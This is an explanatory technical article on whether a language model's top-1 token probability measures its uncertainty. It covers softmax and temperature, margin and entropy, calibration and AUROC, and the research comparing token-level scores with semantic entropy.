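# Top-1 token probability as a measure of a language model's uncertainty, and when it can be trusted

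## What the top-1 probability is and what it is asked to show

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one to add to the text before the next step. The top-1 probability is the largest probability at a step. Machine-learning papers often call it the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, after the function that produces it. Many researchers and developers use it to gauge how sure the model is. For example, a model that puts 0.98 on "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia looks surer than one that puts 0.55 on it.

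A measure of uncertainty can help users decide which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one model's score drops when it is wrong, a user can check the low-scoring answers and rely on the rest. The other model gives similar scores to its right and wrong answers, so the user can't tell which to check. Software that chains several model calls can also use the score to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop. The model computes token probabilities whenever it generates an answer, so they require no extra prompt, unlike a confidence stated in words.

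Training on text teaches a model to estimate which token comes next in documents like those in its training data. The 0.98 is therefore the probability that the word "Canberra" comes next. Treating it as the probability that Canberra is the capital assumes that the two probabilities are close. They often will be, because most documents that raise the question also answer it correctly. Researchers have to measure how close they are in general, and for which models and tasks.

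### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network outputs one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so that they become positive and sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the developer can often set. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 3, 2 and 0, and the temperature is 1. The exponentials are about 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which sum to about 28.47. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (they add up to 1.01 because of rounding), so the top-1 probability is about 0.71.

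Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Scores of 13, 12 and 10 would give the same three probabilities, so the softmax discards any information in the overall level of the scores. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) compares 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions and tests the largest raw score as a separate signal alongside the top-1 probability.

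Temperature changes the probabilities without changing the network. At a temperature of 2, the three tokens above get 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12; at 0.5, they get 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. The tokens keep the same ranking, but the top-1 probability rises from 0.55 to 0.88 for the same model and text. A reported top-1 probability is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the temperature. As the temperature falls towards 0, the top-1 probability approaches 1 whatever the scores, unless the top scores are exactly tied. Google's developer documentation page *Content generation parameters* describes a temperature of 0 as a setting at which the system always selects the most probable token.

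### The sampled token, the margin and the entropy

Three other quantities come from the same set of probabilities, and people often confuse them with the top-1 probability.

The sampled-token probability is the probability of the token that was added to the text. With the scores above and a temperature of 1, the system picks the second token about 26% of the time. When it does, the sampled-token probability is 0.26, while the top-1 probability is still 0.71. A low sampled-token probability can therefore result from random sampling rather than uncertainty. If a model puts 0.97 on one token and 0.03 on another, sampling will sometimes pick the second even though the first is far more likely. The two probabilities are equal under greedy decoding, which always picks the top token and which Plaut and colleagues used.

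Programming interfaces that return these probabilities give them as logarithms, so 0.71 becomes −0.35 and 0.26 becomes −1.35. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived recipe for developers, describes one parameter that returns the log-probability of each output token and another that also returns up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. A developer who turns on only the first gets the sampled-token probability.

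The margin is the top-1 probability minus the probability of the runner-up, 0.45 in the three-token example. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely, which for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens means about 11.5 nats. Two distributions with the same top-1 probability can differ a great deal on both measures:

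| Next-token probabilities | Top-1 | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 nats |
| One token at 0.5, fifty at 0.01 each | 0.5 | 0.49 | 2.65 nats |

By the margin, the first row is more uncertain because its two candidates are tied, while by entropy the second is more uncertain because half its probability is spread over fifty tokens. If the tied candidates are "increases" and "decreases", the first row is the more worrying case, as the margin indicates. The top-1 probability and the margin also require only the two leading tokens, whereas entropy requires all of them. For the second row, an interface that returns 20 candidates would show 0.69 of the probability and omit the other 0.31.

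All of these describe a single step, but most answers take several. The usual extension is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give a sequence probability of 0.35, so longer answers score lower even when each token is equally probable. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often take the geometric mean, which is 0.9 here. Plaut and colleagues avoided the problem by telling each model to reply with a letter and recording the probability at that letter. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that even in multiple-choice tests, the measured confidence depends on which tokens are counted as the answer.

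### Who can read the number

In late 2026, top-1 probabilities are becoming harder to get from the large commercial providers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, has the raw scores and can compute every quantity above at any temperature. OpenAI still provides log-probabilities for some models, but its current developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells customers to remove the log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through before answering, is not "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none"; GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September 2026 confirms that GPT-6 Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. OpenAI's guide does not specify whether its log-probabilities are computed before or after the division by temperature. A developer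 can find out by sending one prompt at two temperatures and comparing the log-probabilities for the first token, which will change with the temperature if they are computed after the division. Google has restricted access further. A late-2025 copy of its *Content generation parameters* offered between 1 and 20 candidate tokens per step, but by July 2026 the page no longer included that section. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities and that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. A reply described this as working as intended for all 3.X models, without mentioning Gemini 4. Since 18 September 2026, according to Google's changelog, only customers who had already been using the 2.5 models can access them.

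### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways, and much of the disagreement about top-1 probability comes from mixing them up.

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of right answers, so that 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are right. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* stresses that calibration concerns average behaviour and not any single prediction. The average can hide large differences between subjects. Suppose half the answers with a score of 0.7 are about history and all of them are right, while the other half are about chemistry and only 40% are right. The score is calibrated across the whole set, but it is too low for history and too high for chemistry.

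The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by their score, takes the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average score, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 100 answers are split into two bins. The first has 60 answers with an average score of 0.95, and 48 of them (80%) are right. The second has 40 answers with an average score of 0.65, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The gap between average score and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The model is overconfident because its average score in the first bin is higher than its accuracy.

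Discrimination is the score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer scores higher in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

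A score can have either property without the other. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose top-1 probability is 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one. The numbers are poor as probabilities, since answers at 0.8 are never right, yet a cut-off at 0.85 catches every error. The reverse case is a model that gives 0.7 to everything and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and provides no help in finding the mistakes. If both models get 70 of 100 answers right, they compare as follows, next to an ideal score:

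| Scores | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on right answers, 0.8 on wrong ones | 0.31 | 1 |
| 1 on right answers, 0 on wrong ones | 0 | 1 |

A user without labelled data needs a calibrated score, which lets them set a threshold in advance. Plaut and colleagues explain that if the score is calibrated, a model that answers only when it exceeds 0.95 will be wrong at most 5% of the time. If the score only discriminates between right and wrong answers, the user has to find a threshold using answers already known to be right or wrong. A small number can be enough; Plaut and colleagues chose their threshold from 20 labelled questions.

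Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on whether they match the actual rate of correct answers. Their objection is fair when someone has to weigh the probability of an error against the harm it would do. But a poor ranking is harder to repair than poor calibration. Mapping every 0.9 to 1 and every 0.8 to 0 would make the second model in the table ideal. A model that gives every answer 0.7 can't be repaired this way, because its scores would still all be equal after rescaling. This matters for common chat models because instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can harm calibration while leaving much of the ranking intact.

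A published ECE depends on how the scores were binned. The ECE of 0.31 in the table assumes that scores of 0.8 and 0.9 fall into different bins. If they shared a bin, its average score would be 0.87 and its accuracy 0.70, and the ECE would drop to 0.17 with no change in the model. ECE also requires a score between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability of being right, so it can't be used with entropy. AUROC works with any score, including entropy once its sign is reversed so that higher means more certain.

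Both measures also require each answer to be marked right or wrong, which can be arbitrary for free text. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo answer trivia questions and graded each answer from 0 to 1 by how much its wording overlapped with a reference answer. They then had to choose a cut-off above which an answer counted as correct. Sequence probability looked worse than rival measures of uncertainty when the cut-off was below 0.2, but best when it was above 0.8. A ranking that reverses with the grading rule is weak evidence for any of the methods. Multiple-choice answers can be marked clearly, so they give more reliable numbers, but they cover a narrower task.

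### Two sources of a low probability

Even when measured exactly, the top-1 probability can't distinguish uncertainty about which answer is correct from a choice among several correct answers. For example, a user asks a model to name a prime number below 10, and the model puts 0.25 on each of 2, 3, 5 and 7. Another user asks for the year of an obscure treaty, and the model puts 0.25 on each of four years. In both cases the top-1 probability is 0.25, the margin is 0 and the entropy is 1.39 nats. But if the system samples from these probabilities, the first answer will always be right, while the second will be wrong at least three times in four. Because the four probabilities are the same in both cases, any method of distinguishing them needs other information, such as what the candidate tokens mean or what the question asked for.

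The literature on uncertainty calls the two sources epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data or a search of the right documents could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself, such as a question with several valid answers, and more knowledge would not remove it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend retrieval or further training for the epistemic kind and abstention for the aleatoric kind. Abstention seems right when the question leaves out something essential, such as which war is meant in "When did the war end?" It makes little sense in the prime number example, where any of the four tokens would be a correct answer.

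Ordinary prose often allows this kind of harmless choice. A model that puts nearly all its probability on Canberra as Australia's capital may still divide its first-token probability among "Canberra", "The", "It" and "Australia's". The top-1 probability at that token will then be low, even though the model is not uncertain about the capital. Huang and colleagues note that next-token scores encode how likely a token is and do not necessarily capture its meaning. The top-1 probability can also be high when the answer is wrong. Once a model has written "Syd" in reply to the same question, the token "ney" will have a probability close to 1 because spelling leaves almost no alternative. What the top-1 probability shows about the answer therefore depends heavily on which token is measured.

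Plaut and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions partly because each has exactly one correct answer, so the experiment did not have to deal with several valid phrasings of it. This allows a clean test of whether the top-1 probability tracks the model's knowledge. But a good result on these questions does not settle how the probability behaves in free text, where uncertainty about the answer and variation in phrasing both affect it.

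Researchers have drawn three conclusions from this. Some hold that the token probability measures uncertainty well if it is read at the right place. Others would measure uncertainty over meanings by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy over the groups (semantic entropy). Still others would rely on a judgement the model makes after it has answered, such as a stated confidence. They disagree about whether a low probability indicates a hard decision or a free choice of words, what instruction tuning does to the probabilities, how many errors models make when the probability is high, and whether the probability remains informative in long outputs.

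## The case for reading uncertainty from the token probability

Training adjusts a language model until its next-token probabilities fit a very large body of text, so these probabilities are the output that training optimises most directly. The model also computes them at every step anyway, whereas checking whether several sampled answers agree means generating extra answers. Defenders of the token probability therefore argue that a developer who wants to know how sure a model is should read the probability first, and that anyone proposing a method that needs more computation should have to show that it does better.

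### From image classifiers to language models

The idea predates large language models. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) studied classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. They found that the largest class probability tended to be lower on inputs the network got wrong than on inputs it got right. The AUROC for separating the two was 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.87 for photographs in 100 categories, 0.82 for deciding whether film reviews were favourable and 0.96 for labelling parts of speech in newspaper text.

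The top probabilities were poor estimates of the chance of being right, though. The digit classifier's top probability averaged 86% on the digits it got wrong and 91% on images of random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the top probability is misleading when read on its own, but ranks right answers above wrong ones reliably enough to catch many errors.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large language models could be calibrated. They tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The questions came from every multiple-choice task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, and from four other sets, including the exam questions of MMLU and the popular misconceptions of TruthfulQA. Each prompt listed the options as (A), (B) and so on, and the researchers read off the probability of each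 letter. The largest models' probabilities came close to the frequencies of right answers. Calibration improved with model size, and improved further when the prompt included a few solved examples.

Much of this depended on the format. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option instead of its letter, and when "none of the above" replaced the last option, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. The letter probabilities were therefore good for comparing concrete options, which is easier than judging whether any one of them is true. Kadavath and colleagues tested the harder task by showing the model one proposed answer at a time, half of them right, and asking for "true" or "false". The largest model was well calibrated here too, but overconfident near 0 and 1, which matters in practice because a cautious user will set a threshold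 near 1.

### Why training on prediction should produce calibration

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that on a large group of two-option questions a model gives its first choice a probability of 0.7, but the first choice is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss on those questions is

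$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If the model gave 0.6 instead, the loss would be about 0.673. The change requires only a rule that turns every 0.7 into 0.6, with no new knowledge about any question. A model that still gives 0.7 at the end of training could easily have had a lower loss.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor of yes-or-no outcomes is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of its outputs would lower its expected loss. The loss must be strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability, as with cross-entropy. If events given a probability of 0.7 happen 60% of the time, remapping 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the loss, but if they happen 70% of the time, 0.7 is already the best single prediction for that group. A calibrated predictor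 can still be far from the best possible one, because calibration only rules out gains from remapping its own outputs.

Minimising the loss does not always produce calibrated probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample in logistic regression, a simple model that can only fit an S-shaped curve. One class of points is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3, so the true probability of the second class is 0 on the left, 0.5 in the overlap and 1 on the right. The best S-curve is badly miscalibrated on these points, and the model cannot represent the correction. A deep network can, because a few extra layers can remap its outputs. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a plausible reason why large networks end up calibrated, without claiming to have proved it.

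The reasoning also concerns the loss on new data, not on the training set. Developers often trained older image classifiers to fit a small dataset almost perfectly, which can make the classifiers overconfident on new images. Language models train on so much text that their losses on training data and new data stay close together.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a simpler version of the argument. They take all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability and consider multiplying those probabilities by a common factor. If some factor other than 1 would lower the loss, training has not reached even a local minimum. This yields calibration only in a weak sense, at a single threshold. A model that gave every text the same probability would be calibrated in this sense even if it had learned nothing about language.

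### From single tokens to whole answers

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the loss argument to answers of several tokens, which can express the same meaning in different words. The paper groups all possible replies to a question into classes by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" share a class, and defines the model's confidence $c$ as the total probability of its most likely class. When the reply is a single letter, each letter is its own class and $c$ is the top-1 probability.

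Their argument has three steps, and only the first has a full proof. It considers adjustments that raise or lower the probability of every reply in the top class by an amount depending only on the confidence:

$$\tilde p(z) \propto p(z)\,e^{\tau(c)} \ \text{ if } z \text{ is in the top class,} \qquad \tilde p(z) \propto p(z) \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $z$ is a reply and $\tau(c)$ is the size of the adjustment, with 0 meaning no change. As $\tau(c)$ increases from 0, the average loss initially changes at the rate $c - \mathrm{acc}(c)$, where $\mathrm{acc}(c)$ is how often the top class is right at that confidence. With a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.6, the rate is 0.1, so making $\tau$ slightly negative lowers the loss. The rate is zero at every confidence level only if confidence always equals accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over its classes if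 and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

The second step assumes that pretraining has already made any helpful adjustment that the model can easily learn. Nakkiran and colleagues state this as an informal assumption. Earlier mathematical work partly supports it by proving a similar result for networks slightly larger than those needed to represent the adjustments.

The third step concerns when the adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely, it has to change the probabilities starting with the first token. To do that correctly, it must estimate how likely it is to answer Paris before it has written anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available at each point in the reply, a small circuit can convert the original next-token probabilities into the adjusted ones. This shows that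 the correction is easy to represent, but it is still a conjecture that training would find it.

Together, these steps lead to the testable prediction that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It only has to anticipate, for example, that it will say Paris about 80% of the time, without having to know which answer is right.

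Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They used two datasets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each question they sampled 50 replies at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the replies with how often that group was right. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they replied in a single word or a full sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, whereas in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests with lettered options, larger models were better calibrated.

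Reasoning step by step before answering made base models underconfident on mathematics problems. Their most common answer on the grade-school problems was almost always right, but its share of the 50 replies was much lower than its accuracy. The theory allows for this, since a model that needs to work out an answer can't predict it from the question. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics was not the cause. The result concerns agreement between separately sampled solutions, not the probability of the final answer token once a solution is written.

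To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers gave each of five Qwen2.5 base models a small add-on and trained it to predict the model's answers directly from the question. The underlying model tended to be well calibrated when the add-on learned this well, and was poorly calibrated when the add-on learned it badly, which happened mostly in the step-by-step setting. The experiment covered only 15 combinations of model and reply style, all on one dataset, so it supports the conjectured steps but does not establish them.

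The support for the top-1 probability is strong but narrow. These experiments measured confidence as a frequency over 50 samples, which requires generating 50 answers. That frequency equals a probability that can be read from a single step only when one token determines the answer.

### What calibration would buy

Plaut and colleagues' example of a 0.95 threshold is one case of a general rule. If a system with a calibrated score $s$ answers only when $s$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$, then among the answers it gives,

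$$P(\text{wrong} \mid s \ge 1-\varepsilon) = 1 - E[\,s \mid s \ge 1-\varepsilon\,] \le \varepsilon$$

The equality follows from calibration, and the inequality holds because every score in the group is at least $1-\varepsilon$. The true error rate is usually below $\varepsilon$. For example, if 100 questions have 50 scores of 0.98, 30 of 0.92 and 20 of 0.6, answering all of them would produce 11.4 errors on average. Withholding the answers that score below 0.9 leaves an average of 3.4 errors in 80 answers, or about 4%, but also loses 12 right answers.

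Users can also set the threshold according to the stakes. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth $-k$, answering is better than staying silent whenever the score exceeds $k/(1+k)$. If an error does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 0.95.

Calibration doesn't limit how many errors a model makes when it answers every question. Kalai and colleagues show that even a base model trained on error-free text will generate falsehoods. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, its error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. But the threshold rule would withhold the answer when a calibrated model has no information about a birthday, because the model would spread its probability over many dates. Kalai and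 colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, as one would expect if no single date had most of the probability.

### Finding the token that carries the answer

The loss argument covers only some of the cases in which people use the top-1 probability. It applies to models trained with cross-entropy, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training or reinforcement learning, and Nakkiran and colleagues found many instruction-tuned models overconfident. It also assumes a temperature of 1, as used to compute the loss in training. Finally, it requires questions that resemble the training text, and the most common answer in that text may be a mistake. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not separate "the truth" from "what humans say", and Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration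 to fail on TruthfulQA for this reason. Yet Kadavath and colleagues' largest models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the answer options, so listing them may make up for some of the mismatch.

The hardest condition to meet is that one identifiable token carries the answer. Many researchers have used the first token of the reply. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this practice on six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers recorded the option letter with the highest probability at the first token, then let the model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option given in the text. On MMLU, with a prompt asking for only a single letter, the two answers differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B and 13.2% for Llama 2 70B. The lowest rate was 9.0%,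 for Mixtral 8x7B. On survey questions about public issues, the two answers differed on up to 66.2% of questions.

Some replies opened with a word such as "Sure", and others were refusals. In both cases the researchers were comparing the probabilities of letters at a point where the model was not about to write one. A sample question in the prompt could also distort the result. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the answers in the text were spread much more evenly. The mismatch also made models look less accurate than they were. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% on MMLU by its text and 34.9% by its first token.

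These models are old, and the first token and text answer disagreed less often in the larger models of each family. But the same fault would recur in any model that opens with something other than its answer. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that text answers were more robust than first-token choices when the researchers altered the questions. The exception was a Mistral model whose first token usually matched its text, for which the two methods were about equally robust. Both results count against measuring the probability at a fixed position, but they don't show how well it measures uncertainty at the token where the answer begins.

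Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured it there. They instructed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions in as few words as possible, then skipped spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. Their score comes from the entropy $H$ of the 100 most likely tokens at that point, rescaled so that 1 means all the probability is on one token:

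$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

Across two datasets of trivia questions, the score had an average AUROC of 0.820. A method that samples ten more answers and checks how many agree in meaning with the original reached 0.793 and needed about 11 times as much generation. The model's stated confidence reached 0.700. The score's lead over the sampling method was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matched. Adding the sampling score to their own raised the AUROC by 0.021 on average, which suggests that the first token already contains much of the information in the extra samples.

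This is good evidence for using $\phi$ to rank short factual answers, and it comes from instruction-tuned models, which the loss argument does not cover. It does not show that $\phi$ is calibrated. Two names tied at 0.5 each would give a $\phi$ of 0.85, but that would not mean an 85% chance of being right. Gabriel and Wang also did not test the top-1 probability itself. It may well perform like $\phi$, since Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a measure equivalent to entropy gave results close to those of the top probability on their classifiers.

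Even the probability of the first token with content can fail to reflect a model's uncertainty about the answer. If the answer is a band, a model may give "The" a probability near 1 and then split the probability of the next token between "Beatles" and "Kinks". Gabriel and Wang's rule would stop at "The" and miss this uncertainty. Short answers and terse prompts make such cases rarer, but in a long reply there may be no single token that determines the answer.

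Classification avoids most of this, because the developer fixes the labels and the first token usually identifies one. In *How Confident Is the First Token?*, Chen, Ju and Qi (2026) scored uncertainty by first-token entropy, adjusted for how common each label is. On a hard event-classification dataset, dropping the least certain 20% of answers raised accuracy from about 51% to 60.9%, so only about one in nine of the dropped answers was right. On an easier dataset, accuracy was only 88.6% even among the most certain tenth of answers. Chen and colleagues warn that a model can give a label high probability merely because it is common. Their adjustment does little to correct this, since it lowers the uncertainty score for common labels and raises it for rare ones.

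The condition can also fail for code. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question and used the entropy of the whole answers to predict which questions a model could solve. On programming problems, this worked less well as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct. As in the prime number example, the probabilities alone aren't enough to tell that the alternatives are all correct. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) describes a detector that receives the candidate tokens as well as their probabilities. It outperformed a plain confidence score in all nine combinations of three models and three question-answering datasets, and it needed only one generated answer.

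## The case for measuring uncertainty over meanings

A next-token probability covers only one way of starting a reply, and most answers can start in several ways. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.35 as the first token, "It" 0.30, "The" 0.25 and "Lyon" 0.05, with the other 0.05 spread over the rest of its vocabulary. The top-1 probability of 0.35 suggests serious doubt, but if replies that begin with "It" or "The" nearly always continue as "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris", about 0.90 of the probability leads to the same answer. If we count the last 0.05 as a single wrong answer, the entropy is 1.37 nats over first tokens and 0.39 over answers.

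Many researchers conclude that uncertainty should be measured over meanings, because token probabilities mix uncertainty about the answer with variation in how it can be phrased. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes the same criticism, but also calls research on uncertainty in language models "still largely heuristic".

### Surface form competition

An early version of the argument concerned multiple-choice tests. Researchers often tested models such as GPT-3 by computing the probability of each option's full text and picking the highest. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) argued that this penalises a right answer that has common synonyms. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may put much of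 its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that isn't an option, and leave less for "whirlpool bath" than for "puddle". GPT-3 correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chose "Canada" when the researchers wrote the right option as "U.S. of A."

Their correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:".

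$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{lead-in})}$$

A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out in the division. With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science questions of OpenBookQA and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easier set of science questions, so it can also discard useful information.

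*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings of the same answer can't change the model's choice if the top option leads the second by more than the total probability of strings outside the list. Suppose the top option has a probability of 0.60, the second has 0.25, and strings outside the list share 0.15. Even if all of the 0.15 went to the second option, the first would still win. But 0.60 can still understate the model's probability for the first answer. If the 0.15 belongs to synonyms of that answer, its total probability is 0.75.

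### Semantic entropy

Holtzman and colleagues' correction needs a list of options. For free text, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it more widely. The method has four steps:

1. Sample several replies to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at a temperature of 1.
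2. Group the replies by mutual entailment. Two replies belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. "Paris" and "a city in France" do not, because the implication runs only one way. A second model makes these judgements.
3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

In symbols, with $s$ for a reply and $c$ for a group,

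$$p(c) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s), \qquad \mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94, and grouping the two Paris replies by meaning lowers it to 0.33. If the second reply were "Rome" instead, the entropy would be 0.94 both before and after grouping.

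A discrete version ignores the probabilities and uses each group's share of the samples. If eight of ten replies are Paris and two are Lyon, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50. This version works with commercial models that don't return log-probabilities.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on base models from the OPT family. With the largest model (30 billion parameters), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Simply counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79.

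Farquhar and colleagues had six instruction-tuned models answer questions from five datasets in full sentences. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, reached 0.698. The gain from grouping is large, but full sentences can be worded in many ways, and the ungrouped entropy was computed from the probabilities of whole sampled sentences. The comparison doesn't show how semantic entropy would perform against the top-1 probability at the token that carries the answer.

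Most of the extra computation goes into generating the additional replies. Grouping ten replies takes up to 45 pairwise comparisons, each made in both directions. It usually takes fewer, because a new reply needs comparing with only one member of each group. Kuhn and colleagues used a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, which added little computation. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with human raters'.

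### Ten samples against one greedy answer

When each possible answer is a single token with its own meaning, as with option letters, grouping answers by meaning changes nothing. Semantic entropy then uses samples to estimate an entropy that a developer can compute exactly from one step. Short factual answers are close to this case, which fits Gabriel and Wang's finding that first-token entropy matched a method based on agreement among samples.

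For longer answers, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that earlier work had often left out the simplest rival. Their score is the product of the top-1 probabilities along one greedy answer, with no adjustment for length. They derive it by changing the rule that scores predictions. A logarithmic rule leads to entropy, which depends on every possible reply. A zero-one rule, which gives credit only when the most likely reply occurs, leads to

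$$U = 1 - \max_s p(s)$$

Finding the most likely reply exactly would require searching every possible reply, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it by taking the top token at each step. They compared the score with semantic entropy computed from ten samples, using three base and three instruction-tuned models and questions from TriviaQA, Google searches and elementary mathematics. The first row of the table gives the average AUROCs over all 18 comparisons, 12 of which used short answers. The other two rows give the averages for full-sentence answers, one for base models and one for instruction-tuned models.

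| Answers | Product of top-1 probabilities | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Full sentences, base models | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Full sentences, instruction-tuned models | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

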